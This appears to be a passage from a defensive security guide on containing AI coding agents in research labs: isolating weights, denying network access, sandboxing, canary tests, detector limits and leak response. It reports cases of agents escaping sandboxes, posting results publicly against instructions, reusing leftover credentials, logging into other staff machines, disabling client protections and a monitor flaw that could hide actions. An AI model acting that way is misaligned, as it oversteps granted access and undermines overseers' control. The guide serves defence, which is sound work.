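An agent can also cause harm when nobody has attacked it. The closest public example to the leak of the thirty lines comes from OpenAI, which in 2026 gave some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask entrants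 to submit to a public GitHub repository. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, which earlier models had given up on, and then posted the schedule on GitHub.

OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record entries cite it, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The loss was small because the work belonged to a public contest. If the schedule had been a secret part of the laboratory's training recipe, closing the post would not have made it secret again.

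OpenAI paused access to the model and turned its failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, although OpenAI gives no counts. Staff judged the actions the safeguards missed to be low severity.

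The breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, went much further. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, while trying to complete cybersecurity tests, also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud and reached credentials for several internal systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents were running without the usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had expected a sandbox to contain them. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary coding assistant would behave, but better evidence of how much an agent can reach after a single barrier fails.

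There were warnings before the July incident. OpenAI says that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had also filled a dormant German wiki with roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters had reported it.

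In August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for model-written programs, fewer privileges and better logs (Constellation Research, *OpenAI*). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that staff must pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within the next 30 minutes.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot and sent it questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that 14 of them contained clues from the agent's task, which concerned a public blog post's author. The clues were harmless, but thirty lines of code could have gone out the same way. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens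 AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It abandoned that model's training and paused work with tools on its most capable models. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

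### Keeping weights and credentials away from the agent

The most effective control is to run agents only on machines that cannot read the weights. An agent on such a machine cannot copy a checkpoint, regardless of the model's output or anything an attacker has planted. This requires the laboratory to remove checkpoint folders from machines with agents and stop the agents' accounts from submitting jobs to machines that have those folders.

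These limits make work harder for researchers who debug code that loads weights. They can give the agent a tiny checkpoint that has the same structure of named parts but much smaller layers filled with random numbers. This is enough to test a loading script, and it doesn't reveal the real weights or dimensions. Researchers still have to debug by hand any problem that appears only at full size.

Code that the agent writes can still reach the weights later. AIShellJack's attacks sometimes succeeded without terminal access because the assistant put harmful calls into source files that a developer would later run. If a researcher copies such a file to a machine with checkpoints, the attack reaches the checkpoints too. The SL5 draft addresses this by requiring code to be tested and signed before it enters an enclave. A laboratory well below SL5 could adopt the same rule for the machines that hold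 its best models.

The agent should also have its own account instead of using the researcher's. For the learning-rate test, this account could read and edit one working copy of the repository and run tests. It would have no SSH keys or cloud tokens, and no permission to push to an outside repository. The researcher would review the change and push it from their own account.

Two of the failures that OpenAI's new monitor missed show what a separate account prevents. In one, the agent noticed that a machine it had been using had disappeared, and logged in to other machines belonging to the same employee. It also tried other employees' machines, without success. In the other, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. Both times, only the employee's own permissions limited what the agent could do. With a separate account,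 it could not have logged in to the employee's other machines or stopped their training jobs.

The account also needs a clean workspace, because agents have used credentials that others left behind. Axios reports that in one OpenAI test, an internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create an administrator credential. OpenAI also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without the Institute's authorisation, reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left where anyone could read it. Making credentials expire within hours and deleting workspaces after each task leaves fewer usable credentials for agents to find.

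Someone has to create the separate accounts, assign rights to each and deal with the errors when an agent lacks a right it needs. That person will be tempted to grant broad access to end the complaints, and after a year of exceptions the agent's account may have much the same rights as the researcher's. An expiry date on each extra right, for instance a week, keeps that from happening unnoticed. The agent can still read everything in the repository it works on, including the thirty lines if they are there.

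### Denying the network by default

An agent that can't open outside connections can't upload the lines, however it got them. Under this rule, the laboratory blocks all traffic from the agent's machine except to the few destinations the agent needs, such as the model API or the proxy, the internal package mirror and the code server.

In October, OpenAI went further and cut off the live internet entirely when training and testing its most capable models, as it explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Agents that need to practise browsing use an "offline world" of web pages that OpenAI has stored and indexed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Maintaining the store is expensive, and the pages go out of date. A coding agent needs less. Package documentation, the reference manual for each library and an internal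 copy of common question-and-answer sites would probably cover most of what it looks up.

This control is weakest at the few connections it permits. After the July incident, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, then set its own agents to attack the environment. In almost every one of these services, the agents found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access, Business Standard reports. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened the network rules. The attacking agents were strong models with a great deal of computing power, and an assistant working on a plotting script is unlikely to try as hard. But the software behind any permitted connection can have flaws, so a laboratory should be able to explain why it needs each connection.

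Blocking outside traffic still leaves internal services open to the agent. OpenAI's timeline of the July incident begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Any internal system that many agents can read and write could carry messages or planted instructions between them. Giving agents read-only access to shared stores prevents most of this, and few coding tasks need more.

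### A sandbox around commands

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on a program. It might let the agent's commands write only in the project folder and read a short list of other folders, and block all network connections. The limits apply to each command as it runs, even if nobody recognised it as dangerous.

A container separates programs from one another but shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine is harder to escape because it runs its own copy of the operating system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists three layers for the company's research systems: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

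Virtual machines can fail as well. Engadget reports that OpenAI's test agents found ways out of theirs, which the company has since closed. OpenAI now says that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. If a laboratory relies on one sandbox product to limit both file and network access, a single flaw could remove both limits. Putting the network block in the firewall, outside the machine, avoids this.

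If the sandbox wraps only shell commands, the client's own file-reading tools and any tool servers the client starts run outside it, so it is safer to put the whole client inside. Researchers should also run code the agent writes in the same sandbox, because a test run in the researcher's ordinary terminal has all the researcher's permissions, even if it has already passed inside the sandbox.

Sandboxes are inconvenient for machine learning work because training code needs accelerators, large datasets and special drivers, each of which requires an opening in the sandbox. A laboratory can prepare one standard image with these openings made and checked, so that researchers don't make their own. Quick tests on a small model need little more than one accelerator and a sample of the data.

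### Versions, settings and approvals

Pinning the client's version keeps everyone's assistant unchanged until staff have checked the new release. This protects against compromised updates and unannounced changes in what the client sends, but it also delays security fixes. Liu and colleagues list flaws in Cursor that affected version 1.7 and earlier, others that lasted until version 2.0, and one that lasted until 2.3. A laboratory that stayed on 1.7 would have kept all of these flaws. Security fixes for the client therefore need the same fast route as fixes for a proxy.

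Centrally managed settings stop researchers and agents from loosening the client's safeguards. An administrator writes the settings into a file that neither the researcher's account nor the agent's can change. The file can forbid automatic approval, restrict add-ons to an internal list and lock the model's address. If Copilot had kept its approval setting in such a file, planted text could not have led the agent to change it.

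These settings apply only to the client that reads them. In another failure that OpenAI's monitor missed, a model started a second Codex session with an option that turns off the program's protections, although it didn't need that option. A software rule that allows only the approved client, with dangerous options disabled, would have blocked that session. Researchers will have to ask for unusual tools, and if the answer takes three weeks, they will probably work around the rule.

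Human approval comes last because it depends on attention. In the earlier estimate, a heavy user's clients make 2,000 requests a day. If one in four led to a command that needed approval, the researcher would face 500 prompts a day. At ten seconds each, these would take 83 minutes, and few people would keep reading them carefully. Huang and colleagues call this click fatigue, and describe a harmful command slipping through when the user approves a whole batch at once. Unit 42's advice to review every command and all code before running it is sound for someone who uses an assistant occasionally, but does not suit someone who runs several agents all day.

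Approval prompts work better when other controls make them rare. Inside a sandbox with no network, most commands can run without a prompt. The client would ask only before an action with effects outside the sandbox, such as pushing code, installing an add-on or submitting a large cluster job. That might mean ten prompts a day. Each prompt should state the action's effect in plain words, for example "send 14 files to an outside server", since a researcher may not understand the command itself.

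An approval prompt also covers only one action. OpenAI found that each step of a long session could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved, so its new monitor follows the entire session. Claude Code's auto mode saves the researcher's attention but also relies on a model's judgement. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with tools. It deliberately made its first monitor too cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. The Straits Times reports that METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

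### Models that researchers run themselves

A researcher can avoid both the proxy and the internal service by running an open-weight model on their own workstation. A model with 27 billion parameters takes about 13.5 GB at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on a single good graphics card. The code stays on the machine, which suits a laboratory worried about sharing code with providers, and the assistant keeps working when the shared service is busy.

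When an agent uses a locally run model, no request passes through a proxy, so the laboratory has no record of what the model read or what it asked the client to do. If the agent deletes a dataset or copies a restricted file into the wrong folder, the only evidence may be a transcript on the same machine. The agent also has the same access to the researcher's files and credentials as one that calls an outside model, and any weights the researcher downloads without checking may have been tampered with.

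The smaller models that fit on a workstation may also be worse at warning the user. In the tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Claude Code named the planted guidance file in about two thirds of its final messages, while the OpenCode client, running Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rarely did. In 18 OpenCode sessions, the model's reasoning identified the file as an attack, but the final message mentioned the file in only four of them, so a researcher who reads only that message would usually miss the attack. Recognising the attack also did not reliably protect the code.

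AI laboratories have a further problem because their researchers, unlike those at other companies, have access to strong unreleased models. A researcher might use a checkpoint from their own experiment as a coding assistant, out of curiosity or because it is better than the available assistants. This would put the weights and an agent under one account on one machine, which the strongest control is meant to prevent. OpenAI warns that models in development may not have completed safety and alignment training, so this assistant could be more likely to take actions that nobody asked for.

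A ban on local models is hard to enforce where everybody works with models. A program that loads 14 GB into a graphics card stands out on an ordinary office network, but on a research cluster it looks like any evaluation job. The laboratory can list the jobs that open a network port and answer requests, but many legitimate experiments do that too.

The laboratory should probably offer an approved way to run a coding agent on a local model. It can publish a package that contains a model runner, a few open-weight models that staff have already checked, and a client with managed settings. The runner would accept requests only from its own machine, and the agent would work under its own account inside the standard sandbox. Unreleased checkpoints should have separate, strict rules, under which researchers who want to use one as an assistant would call it through the enclave's model API.

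The package can replace the missing proxy log by copying the client's saved transcript to a central store. As with the proxy log, a program running under a different account from the agent should send each entry as soon as the client writes it.

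## Testing the arrangement and reading its logs

An assistant works just as well for a researcher when it reaches its provider by an unintended route as when it uses the approved one. Mistakes in a proxy, firewall rule or sandbox therefore tend to go unreported, and a laboratory has to find them by trying to get data out of its own environment.

Control SC-7(10) in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue on which the SL5 draft builds, provides the formal basis for this testing. It requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration (the removal of data without permission) and to test for it at a frequency the organisation chooses. NIST applies the control to accidental as well as deliberate removal, so it covers an agent that sends out thirty unpublished lines while fixing a test. NIST's suggestions include penetration testing, comparing traffic with the expected volume and type, and watching for beaconing,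 the repeated connections a hidden program makes to its controller. Thiergart and colleagues quote the control and add their bandwidth cap, but set no test frequency. A laboratory could reasonably test after every client update and every change to the firewall, proxy or sandbox, and at least monthly.

### Five tests

The tester should use a standard research machine with an ordinary researcher's rights, and preferably should not be the person who built the controls. One open route is enough for a leak, so the arrangement fails the test if the tester finds any.

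| Test | What the tester does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Records all traffic from the machine during a scripted session and overnight | Every hostname is on the permitted list |
| Canaries | Has an agent work in a restricted repository that contains marked strings | The proxy refuses every request containing one and raises an alert within 15 minutes |
| Foreign key | Sends requests with the key of an outside account that the laboratory opened for the test | The outside account records no requests |
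| Proxy down | Stops the proxy, then uses the assistant | Every request fails, and the firewall records no successful connection to a provider |
| Checkpoints | Tries to list a checkpoint folder under the agent's account, directly and through a cluster job | The system refuses both times |

### Matching every destination to the list

The laboratory should decide for itself which hosts to permit, because vendors write their lists to keep the product working. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* lists seven hosts for Claude Code, including a download server and a GitHub address for release notes. An earlier version listed three, two of which, for metrics and error reports, are missing from the current table. Augment Code, another vendor, recommends a wildcard entry so that new subdomains work without further configuration, which means nobody at the laboratory decides whether to allow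 them. If the client calls the proxy and updates from an internal mirror, and an administrator has turned off the web-fetch check, none of Anthropic's seven hosts should appear in the traffic capture.

The tester should record traffic at the firewall or the machine's network interface, because some of it ignores the client's proxy settings. In Claude Code, setting `NO_PROXY` to an asterisk makes every request bypass the network proxy. In Amazon's coding assistant Kiro, signing in opens the browser, which doesn't use the proxy configured in the editor. The list of permitted destinations that a client enforces can differ from the one an administrator entered. In Claude Desktop, for example, Anthropic adds its own API address to the agent's list unless the administrator disables usage telemetry.

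Using the same scripted session each time makes captures comparable. The script should sign in, run a 30-request task, fetch a web page, install an extension and use the feedback command, then leave the client idle overnight to catch updates and beaconing.

The tester can read the requests as well as their destinations by routing them through a server that decrypts them and installing that server's certificate on the machine. Claude Code trusts the operating system's certificates by default. Anthropic warns that some inspection proxies mishandle compressed request bodies. A plain text search of compressed data would find nothing, so before trusting an empty result, the tester should send a known string and confirm that the search finds it.

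### Planting canaries

A canary is a harmless marker string whose appearance in the wrong place reveals a leak. Sixteen random characters are enough, because no real file will contain the same sequence by chance. Each file should have a different canary, so that a match identifies the file it came from.

An agent may read only part of a file, so the tester should place canaries at the top of a file, in the middle of a function, in a notebook's saved output and in a file name. A test script should also print a canary. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) lists printed output among the channels that existing secret detectors don't cover.

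A tester can check the proxy's pattern rules with fake access keys, but the characters around a key affect whether a scanner finds it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from each scanner rule and placed them as they appear in real code. Her own open-source scanner found more than 99.7 percent of them in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52 percent when the key ended in a hyphen. She estimates that the hyphen problem would affect one key in 64 in one common format. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, accepts only certain characters after a key. When other characters followed, it missed every key for six of the nine types it could detect. Both scanners might have caught a single fake key in quotation marks, so the tester should also put keys in a configuration file, in a function call, at the end of a sentence and before unusual punctuation.

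The tester should also describe a made-up technique to the agent in plain English. The proxy will almost certainly let the description through, and the laboratory should record this as a known gap so nobody later assumes the filter catches such descriptions.

A refused request can still reveal a fault. If the proxy blocks a request containing a canary from another researcher's home directory, the agent has still read a file it should not have been able to read.

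Canaries are also useful after the test. If the laboratory has trained an internal assistant on its own code, someone without access to the restricted repository can give the assistant the text that comes before a canary and ask it to continue. If the assistant produces the canary, it has learned restricted code and could repeat it to other teams. A fake cloud key with no permissions can also stay in place permanently. Any attempt to use the key appears in the cloud provider's log and shows that someone has read the file containing it.

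### Foreign keys, outages and checkpoints

The tester should try the outside account's key in a direct connection to the provider, in a request through the proxy and in the client's own settings. If the laboratory permits a cloud platform that hosts models, the tester needs an outside account there too. The provider may receive a request before rejecting it, so an error message on the researcher's screen doesn't prove that the text stayed inside. Whether the test passes therefore depends on the outside account's usage record. The tester should also check the firewall for connections that bypassed the proxy.

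Parts of a proxy can fail separately, and the laboratory should decide in advance what happens to requests in each case. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules for PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens a day. The gateway blocks a request if access control is unavailable or a required check for sensitive data can't finish, but it keeps traffic running if the metrics service is down. That last rule makes sense for metrics, but a laboratory that needs its log to reconstruct a leak should stop requests when it can't record them.

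The tester can stop the scanner, then the log store, then the whole proxy, preferably on a test copy so that 200 researchers don't lose their assistant. They should also cancel a request halfway through and check that it still appears in the log. PayPal's gateway writes a usage record even when the client disconnects mid-reply.

For the checkpoint test, the tester should run the listing command under the agent's account instead of only asking the agent to do it. A model may decline to open a folder called "checkpoints" even when the account has permission, and a planted instruction might get it to open the folder. The account should not be able to list the folder, because file names alone can reveal unreleased models. The tester should repeat the attempt in a cluster job, since a job may run on a machine that can read the weights.

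### Repeating the tests

A laboratory that pins the client's version can run the tests on each new release before researchers receive it. Most of the steps can be scripted, and the most useful output is a list of differences from the previous version, such as a new hostname or a larger first request. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait for an overnight capture, so staff can run the four short tests, install the fix and finish the capture afterwards.

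Changes to the laboratory's own rules also need testing. Mishra's first fix for the hyphen problem looked reasonable but stopped two rules from catching keys they had caught before, and she found this only by rerunning all the tests.

### What 400 alerts a day cost

A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the running example's requests raises 400 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reading them takes 33 hours, which is more than four analysts can do in a working day. If ten requests a day contain a secret and the detector flags nine of them, the analysts open about 45 alerts for each real one, and they will probably start closing alerts without reading them carefully.

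The table shows how four changes would affect that load. The alert rate for narrower rules and the figures for baselines are assumptions.

| Change | Alerts a day | Analyst time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 33 hours | Whatever the detector misses |
| Read a random tenth of the alerts | 40 | 3.3 hours | Nine in ten leaks that raise a single alert |
| Raise one alert for each piece of text, however often the client resends it | 21 | 1.8 hours | A secret split across several steps, if no single piece looks suspicious |
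| Flag only canaries, copies of restricted code and known key formats (0.005 percent false alarms) | 20 | 1.7 hours | Paraphrased techniques, rewritten code and unfamiliar key formats |
| Compare each of 50 repositories with its own past traffic, with a limit that an ordinary day exceeds once in 50 | 1, at 30 minutes | Half an hour | The thirty lines, slow theft, and leaks that were already going on when the baseline was set |

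Repeated alerts make sampling more effective. A file that an agent reads early in the 30-request session can go out 27 times. If the detector flags it each time and analysts read a tenth of the alerts, they have a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one. Merging repeated alerts removes that advantage, so a laboratory that merges them should read all the alerts that remain. In this example, that takes less time than sampling if the same piece of text causes the repeated alerts.

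Per-repository baselines can also reduce false alarms from the other rules. A repository full of file fingerprints will repeatedly set off a rule that looks for long random strings, and an analyst can mark those strings as harmless in that repository only. An attacker who knew this could disguise stolen data as a fingerprint there, so the exception should cover only specific strings wherever possible.

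Sampling requests that raised no alert can reveal leaks that the rules miss, but it can't show that there are none. If analysts read 100 such requests a day for 30 days and find no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, which is 400 leaking requests a day out of 400,000. Reading the samples also exposes researchers' private text, so it needs the same approval as any other use of the full log.

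A laboratory can measure a new rule's alert rate before relying on it. PayPal first runs new controls in "shadow mode", in which the gateway records what a rule would have done without enforcing it. A week of this would replace the assumed 0.1 percent with a measured rate. The existing rules should stay on during the trial, because the new rule won't block anything.

The laboratory should also track how many alerts analysts close each day against how many arrive. *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, the US Department of War's guidance for its software teams, recommends a similar ratio for reviewers of AI-written code and calls review that can't keep pace "compliance theater". If a queue of alerts keeps growing, the laboratory should narrow the rules that trigger them or hire more analysts.

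### How well detectors work on prompts

A detector's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and its recall is the share of real secrets it finds.

Real conversations contain far more strings that look like keys than actual keys. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used pattern rules to search a public collection of ChatGPT conversations about code and flagged 1,380 of them. A trained classifier then removed those whose "keys" it judged to be placeholders, leaving 209. Manual inspection found real secrets in 111, so almost half of the remaining alerts were false, although the classifier had been 99.71 percent accurate on invented examples. These counts don't show how many real secrets the classifier discarded.

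Detectors do better on code, where a variable name often identifies the secret. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that a laboratory can run on its own machines to find personal data and secrets. On a collection of code containing credentials, it reached 75 percent precision and 96.5 percent recall, counted by token. On short invented sentences, its recall for secrets was 71 percent when the words before the secret identified it, 42 percent when the words after it did, and 36 percent when the sentence gave no hint. An agent that prints an access token without a label produces text like the last case. They also warn that the filter can miss key formats specific to one project, which a laboratory's internal systems may well use.

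Running several scanners together can still miss credentials. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) collected 194 real credentials from the live JavaScript code of 113 enterprise web applications. Nine production scanners together missed 27 of them, or 14 percent, which only human analysts found. Web code differs from prompts, so the share could be higher or lower in an assistant's traffic.

Results are worse for confidential material that has no fixed form, such as the thirty lines. *PolicyGuard* (2026) explains that pattern-based filters can't tell that text marked "internal only" is restricted, or distinguish a live cloud key from an example in documentation. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that also compares prompts with a map of a company's internal knowledge. It reports 92 percent precision and 87 percent recall overall, but its results table shows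 only 41 percent precision and 68 percent recall on invented company scenarios, where the filter flagged 79 percent of the harmless prompts. Simple pattern rules had the same recall and flagged 50 percent of the harmless prompts. These percentages correspond to a test of only about 50 prompts, so a larger test could easily change the ranking. Still, a filter that flagged even 1 percent of harmless requests would raise 4,000 alerts a day in the running example.

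*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports 73 percent precision and 69 percent recall for a pattern-based guard. Every wrong block came from a harmless number that looked sensitive, such as a 16-digit order reference that resembled a card number. The test prompts were deliberately difficult, and the paper warns against treating the figures as rates for ordinary traffic.

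None of these tests used a coding agent's traffic, in which most text is repeated and real secrets are probably rare. Precision would be lower on that traffic even if the detector's error rates stayed the same, because harmless requests would far outnumber leaks. Sasidharan and colleagues call detection probabilistic and say it reduces exposure but does not guarantee that no sensitive value leaves. A laboratory can reasonably rely on detectors to catch most keys in familiar formats, but not to protect unpublished techniques.

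### Responding to a confirmed leak

Suppose the security team finds the thirty lines in a request sent on 3 March. The researcher was working on plotting scripts, and the agent had opened a notebook in the home directory that contained a pasted copy of them. The team should end the session, because the client will otherwise keep resending the notebook. It should also copy the transcript and log entries before anyone deletes files.

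The team should then replace every key that appeared in the session and cancel the old ones before investigating further. Replacing a key may be inconvenient for an hour, but anyone who has a live key can keep using it. *WildCode Revisited* omits its list of leaked keys because some were still in use. The team should also check what each old key was used for between the leak and its cancellation. If one of them gave access to a machine that holds checkpoints, they need to check that machine's outbound traffic for signs that weights were stolen.

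In its deletion request to the provider, the team should give the account, times and request identifiers and ask for written confirmation. The request should cover ordinary logs, uploaded files, anything sent through the feedback command and any copy kept because a safety classifier flagged the session. Under zero data retention there may be little to delete, but the team should still ask about flagged copies. If the text went through a personal account, the researcher will have to make the request. Any outside tool server that received the text needs a separate request, which its operator may ignore. A court order may prevent deletion, and deletion can't undo a theft that has already happened.

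Next, the laboratory has to decide whether to treat the technique as lost. The decision should involve someone who understands the technique's value and someone from security, since the team that leaked it has a reason to play down the damage. It depends mainly on who could have read the text.

| Where the lines went | Reasonable assumption |
|---|---|
| The provider, through the laboratory's account with zero data retention, and no known break-in | Exposed but not lost; reopen the case if the provider later reports a break-in |
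| The provider, through the laboratory's account, stored for up to 30 days | Probably not lost, if the provider deletes the text and finds no unusual access |
| A personal account that allows training on its data | Possibly lost, and more likely so if the provider competes with the laboratory |
| An attacker's account or an unknown server | Lost |
| A public page or repository | Lost, even if staff removed it quickly |

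Treating a technique as lost means the laboratory stops counting on it for an advantage over competitors and lifts restrictions that existed only to protect it. The laboratory should also check what else the text revealed, such as the name of an unreleased model. If competitors would probably discover the technique within a month anyway, a long investigation isn't worthwhile.

Finally, the laboratory should change the rule that allowed the leak so that outside assistants start only in workspaces that contain nothing but cleared repositories. Blocking that one notebook would leave every other file in the home directory readable. Other restricted code may have left by the same route before 3 March, and the team can search the log's fingerprints for it. The tester should then put a canary in a home-directory notebook, repeat the plotting session and add that case to the regular tests.
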